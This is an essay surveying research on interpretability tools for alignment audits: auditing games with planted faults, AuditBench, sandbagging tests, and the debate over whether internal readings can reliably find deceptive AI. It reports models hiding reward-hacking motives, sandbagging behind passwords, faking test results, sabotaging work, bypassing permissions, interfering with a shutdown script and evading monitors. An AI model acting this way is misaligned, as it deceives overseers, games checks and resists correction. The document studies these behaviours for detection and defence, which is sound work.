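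If the model is sincerely mistaken, its internal state may contain no evidence of the mistake. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that Google's Gemma 3 27B made when explaining a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names probably caused the mistake.

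An autoencoder's description of Gemma's activations included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This seems to be an accurate reading of a false belief, but an operator would have to run the function or work through the arithmetic to find out that the belief is false. A probe for uncertainty might catch a mistake like this, but only if the model had some doubt. If the bank's chatbot learned a false interest rate in training, the error would be just as hard to detect from its activations.

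Other faults lie outside the model. The self-driving car's planner received no information about cyclists, so its activations could hardly show that one was missing. The rigged arithmetic tool's answer was wrong and Opus 4.6's was right, but the descriptions of the model's activations still mentioned deception. An operator who relied on those descriptions might have investigated the model and left the broken tool in use.

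Normal readings are therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct. The bank still has to check some unflagged answers and test the databases and tools that the chatbot uses.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it without knowing what it was. The game remains the best evidence that internal readings can help people find a hidden fault.

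The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. To give it this motive, Anthropic's researchers first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

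The chocolate was a symptom, and to win, a team had to find the motive behind it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams productively used interpretability tools, which help people understand a model's internals.

With only four teams, the result can't show how often such tools help, and a team that used them productively might also have won without them. Access to the training data also matters, because the invented documents describe the biases outright. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on that access. They cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that AI agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder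 may have worked partly as a complicated way to search the documents. A company that rents a model from its developer usually doesn't have such data.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

AI agents can start the game afresh as often as researchers like, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

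Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a different agent and their natural language autoencoder. With the autoencoder, their agents won 12% to 15% of attempts without any training data. In a typical win, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations, which labelled the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents, but the researchers built the autoencoder from a copy of the target, so it started with whatever the target had learned from those documents.

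The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd habits to a motive, but it did not help them find significantly more habits. An autoencoder that read activations from just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while one that read them two-thirds of the way through revealed individual biases but not what linked them. An auditor with only the second autoencoder would have missed the motive even though the tool was working.

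Agents that could search only the first-stage documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data looked mainly in the later training stages, where they expected the fault to have started. When the search was limited to first-stage documents, a plain text search found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder was close to a distraction.

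### Larger tests and other kinds of fault

Testing a tool on a single target can't show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method that also penalised confessions.

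An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best addition, which did not use the model's internals, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the target continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. The same technique without the helper gave no improvement, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

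The effect of the internals-based tools depended on how the researchers trained the target. The table shows the average effect of five such tools relative to chat alone.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Confessions penalised | −3.5 points |
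| Example conversations | Confessions penalised | −3.8 points |

The tools helped the agent with the easiest targets but hindered it with the hardest. They had some clear successes that don't show in the average. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent detected this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it detected this in 15 with the helper model's openings.

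An investigator agent can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool produces it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable investigator might use more of the evidence.

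*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and running deception probes.

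The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Labeling all five harmless would have been right for three. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger on many of the tests and did better than the other methods, but the double negatives also triggered them. The auditors had trouble knowing which readings to believe.

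In a second phase, the auditors could train the models further. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training anyway. A developer who wants an accurate test score doesn't need to know which models were sandbagging if the training stops all of them from doing it.

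Auditors may not need internal readings when a model misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one researcher at Anthropic two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor. Three of the five models tested had learned to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. By reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, the researcher correctly judged whether each model was a saboteur. The automated auditor flagged only one saboteur. It had marked incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts in one report. A dashboard that averages its readings over a whole service could lose evidence in the same way.

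All these games depend on faults that researchers planted, and how they plant them affects the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a test model talked about its planted bias and how well an auditing agent did by chatting with it. A tool may therefore look impressive in one game only because the test model talked readily about its bias.

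### A test on faults that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting odd behaviour that arose on its own, such as Gemma's mistake about the code. An AI agent read models' answers, mostly to real user prompts, and picked out unexpected ones. It then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Each edit gave the researchers a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the inputs would change Gemma's description of the code.

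They asked Claude Opus 4.8 these questions. It could read the conversation but not run the edited prompt. In some trials it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools made its predictions more accurate. This was true for both models under study, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't improve the predictions either.

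Opus paid attention to the tools, which sometimes helped but at other times misled it or left out the relevant information. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the conversation usually showed those already, and the descriptions lacked the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

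This affects how far anyone should trust explanations drawn from readings. In its safety reports on new models, Anthropic has written, for example, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view, which is a causal claim. They advise treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most of the behaviours in their test were simple, and that a model may represent a deliberate trick more distinctly than a slip in arithmetic. The tools may therefore do better on the cases that worry safety researchers most, but this test provides no evidence that they do.

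### Training a model on its own readings

A developer with a good probe for invented facts may want to use it in training by rewarding the model whenever the probe's score is low. The score can then fall because the model invents less or because the probe misses more. Suppose the bank's chatbot invents 100 loan terms a week, and a probe flags 65 of them before training but only 10 afterward. The chatbot may now invent about 15 terms, with the probe still catching 65% of them, or it may still invent 100, with the probe catching 10%. The display looks the same either way, and the bank can tell the difference only by checking the answers against something other than the probe.

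Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. Training this way may therefore stop the monitor from detecting a fault without fixing the fault.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, nonetheless used probes as a training signal, with precautions. Their aim was to make Gemma 3 12B invent fewer facts in long answers. The system works in four steps:

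1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is invented.
2. The system shows the model each suspicious claim and asks it to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. Two further probes score the withdrawals and corrections.
4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The main precaution, in the third step, is that the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The model in training therefore can't raise its score by rearranging its own activations, only by changing what it writes. The researchers also multiplied the score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so that strange text would not score well. They did not train the model against the two probes meant to detect invented claims, which leaves those probes more trustworthy as a warning.

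The complete system produced 58% fewer invented facts than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model inventing less in the first place. The withdrawals and corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and inserting them while the model was still writing accounted for 35, because it made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no new training, the original model invented about 31% fewer facts. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the readings during the conversation, which carries none of the risk of training on them.

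Prasad and colleagues checked whether the improvement was real. A model can invent fewer facts by making fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's, and the largest drop was two points on a test of general knowledge. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Google's Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so writing quality had not obviously suffered. The scoring probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that training had not distorted what they measure.

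Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged whether the facts were invented, so the main result doesn't depend on the probes' own scores. But Gemini also labelled the examples used to train the probes. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes would have learned to accept it too, and the final count would not include it. The researchers audited the labels by hand to limit this risk.

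The probe for invented claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, but in use the system caught only 56% of the invented facts, and the model handled 42% of those badly. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier for the model than fooling the frozen probes, at least over 360 training steps, though they accept that longer training might change this.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a system of agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. The component that turns internal signals into a reward stays fixed while the agents learn. The paper suggests updating this component during training as a next step. That would help it keep up with changes in the agents, but it would also make it harder to tell whether a rising reward came from better answers or from a change in how the reward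 is calculated.

### How much reliability to expect

In his spring 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bets strongly that the field will get there within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He argues that the alternative is weak because asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

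In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agrees about that weakness but thinks internal methods have equally deep problems. Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and used to hold the more hopeful view. Current tools make errors even when the model isn't hiding anything, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't easily show that they didn't miss it. To get around this, one reader of the essay suggested running only the parts of the model that researchers understand. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts they try to explain.

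The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Nanda added a note admitting that he first wrote the essay to refute a stronger claim than Amodei had made. Their standards also differ. Amodei wants to detect most problems, while Nanda's rough idea of high reliability is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, against systems far more capable than people. A tool could therefore meet Amodei's standard and still fall well short of Nanda's.

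I don't think the auditing results support even the first standard yet. The tools have found some well-hidden faults, but they made little difference on most targets in AuditBench and none in the test on natural behaviour.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, and told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. A readout that misses 40% of failures and a text monitor that misses 30% would together miss 12% if their misses were independent. They won't be independent for sincere mistakes, where the activations and the text may both lack a warning.

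The interview also includes a problem that Nanda's team diagnosed without internal readings. A model had interfered with a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like a wish to survive. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its maths problems first, as instructed. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance dropped to zero. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the team had given up trying to understand models completely and was choosing work that it could test on current models.

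Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* that even if an alarm correctly showed a model planning to deceive its operators, nobody would know how to make the model care about the right things. They add that engineers under pressure might retrain it until the alarm stopped, which could teach it to hide its plans. Yudkowsky and Soares think reading a model's thoughts would be helpful but would not solve the problem. They expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous and think humanity should stop building such systems.

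This objection is too pessimistic about ordinary faults. Anthropic's researchers used the readings about language to find faulty training data, which a developer can correct, and the bank's reviewer can withhold a doubtful answer without knowing how to repair the chatbot. These faults have a limited cause or a safe fallback. A model whose aims conflict with its operators' has neither, unless the operators are willing to switch it off. The objection is therefore about whether people would act on a reading when acting would require a large sacrifice.

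### Whether a reading would persuade anyone

Suppose a well-tested readout indicates that an action proposed by an AI would have terrible consequences, but people can't see why, even after an explanation. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) doubts that this would convince a company to withdraw a profitable model. He thinks most people would want to see the model do something plainly harmful, and even that might not be enough.

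Greenblatt still sees uses for internal evidence. Researchers could use it to find a prompt on which the model visibly misbehaves, although they must not search so hard that any model would eventually look bad. Engineers who do believe the readings could take more precautions. A company could also decide in advance how it will respond to such evidence, so that nobody has to be persuaded when it appears.

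Rohin Shah replied in the comments that hardly anyone proposes relying on the reading alone. If a deception probe raises an alarm, researchers would investigate and either produce evidence that others can understand or find that the alarm was false. Shah worried that the essay might put people off useful work on probes. Greenblatt answered that people often discuss internal tests without saying how they would lead to visible evidence, and later pointed to the essay in which Amodei hopes to catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts.

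The experiments give each of them some support. In AuditBench, features about regulation led the agent to question the model about AI policy until its bias showed in its answers, which is the process Shah describes. In the sandbagging game, auditors had to back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear. The probes had detected a real sandbagger, but their readings were hard to interpret and check, so they counted for less as evidence than they should have.

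Another commenter, Francesca Gomez, compared internal readings to an EEG, a recording of electrical activity in the brain. Doctors sometimes treat a patient because of an EEG even when there are no outward symptoms, since certain patterns have proved to be early warnings. Operators could trust a deception probe in the same way if its alarms had regularly come before deception that people could see. Showing this would require many confirmed cases, and so far most come from models that researchers trained to misbehave.
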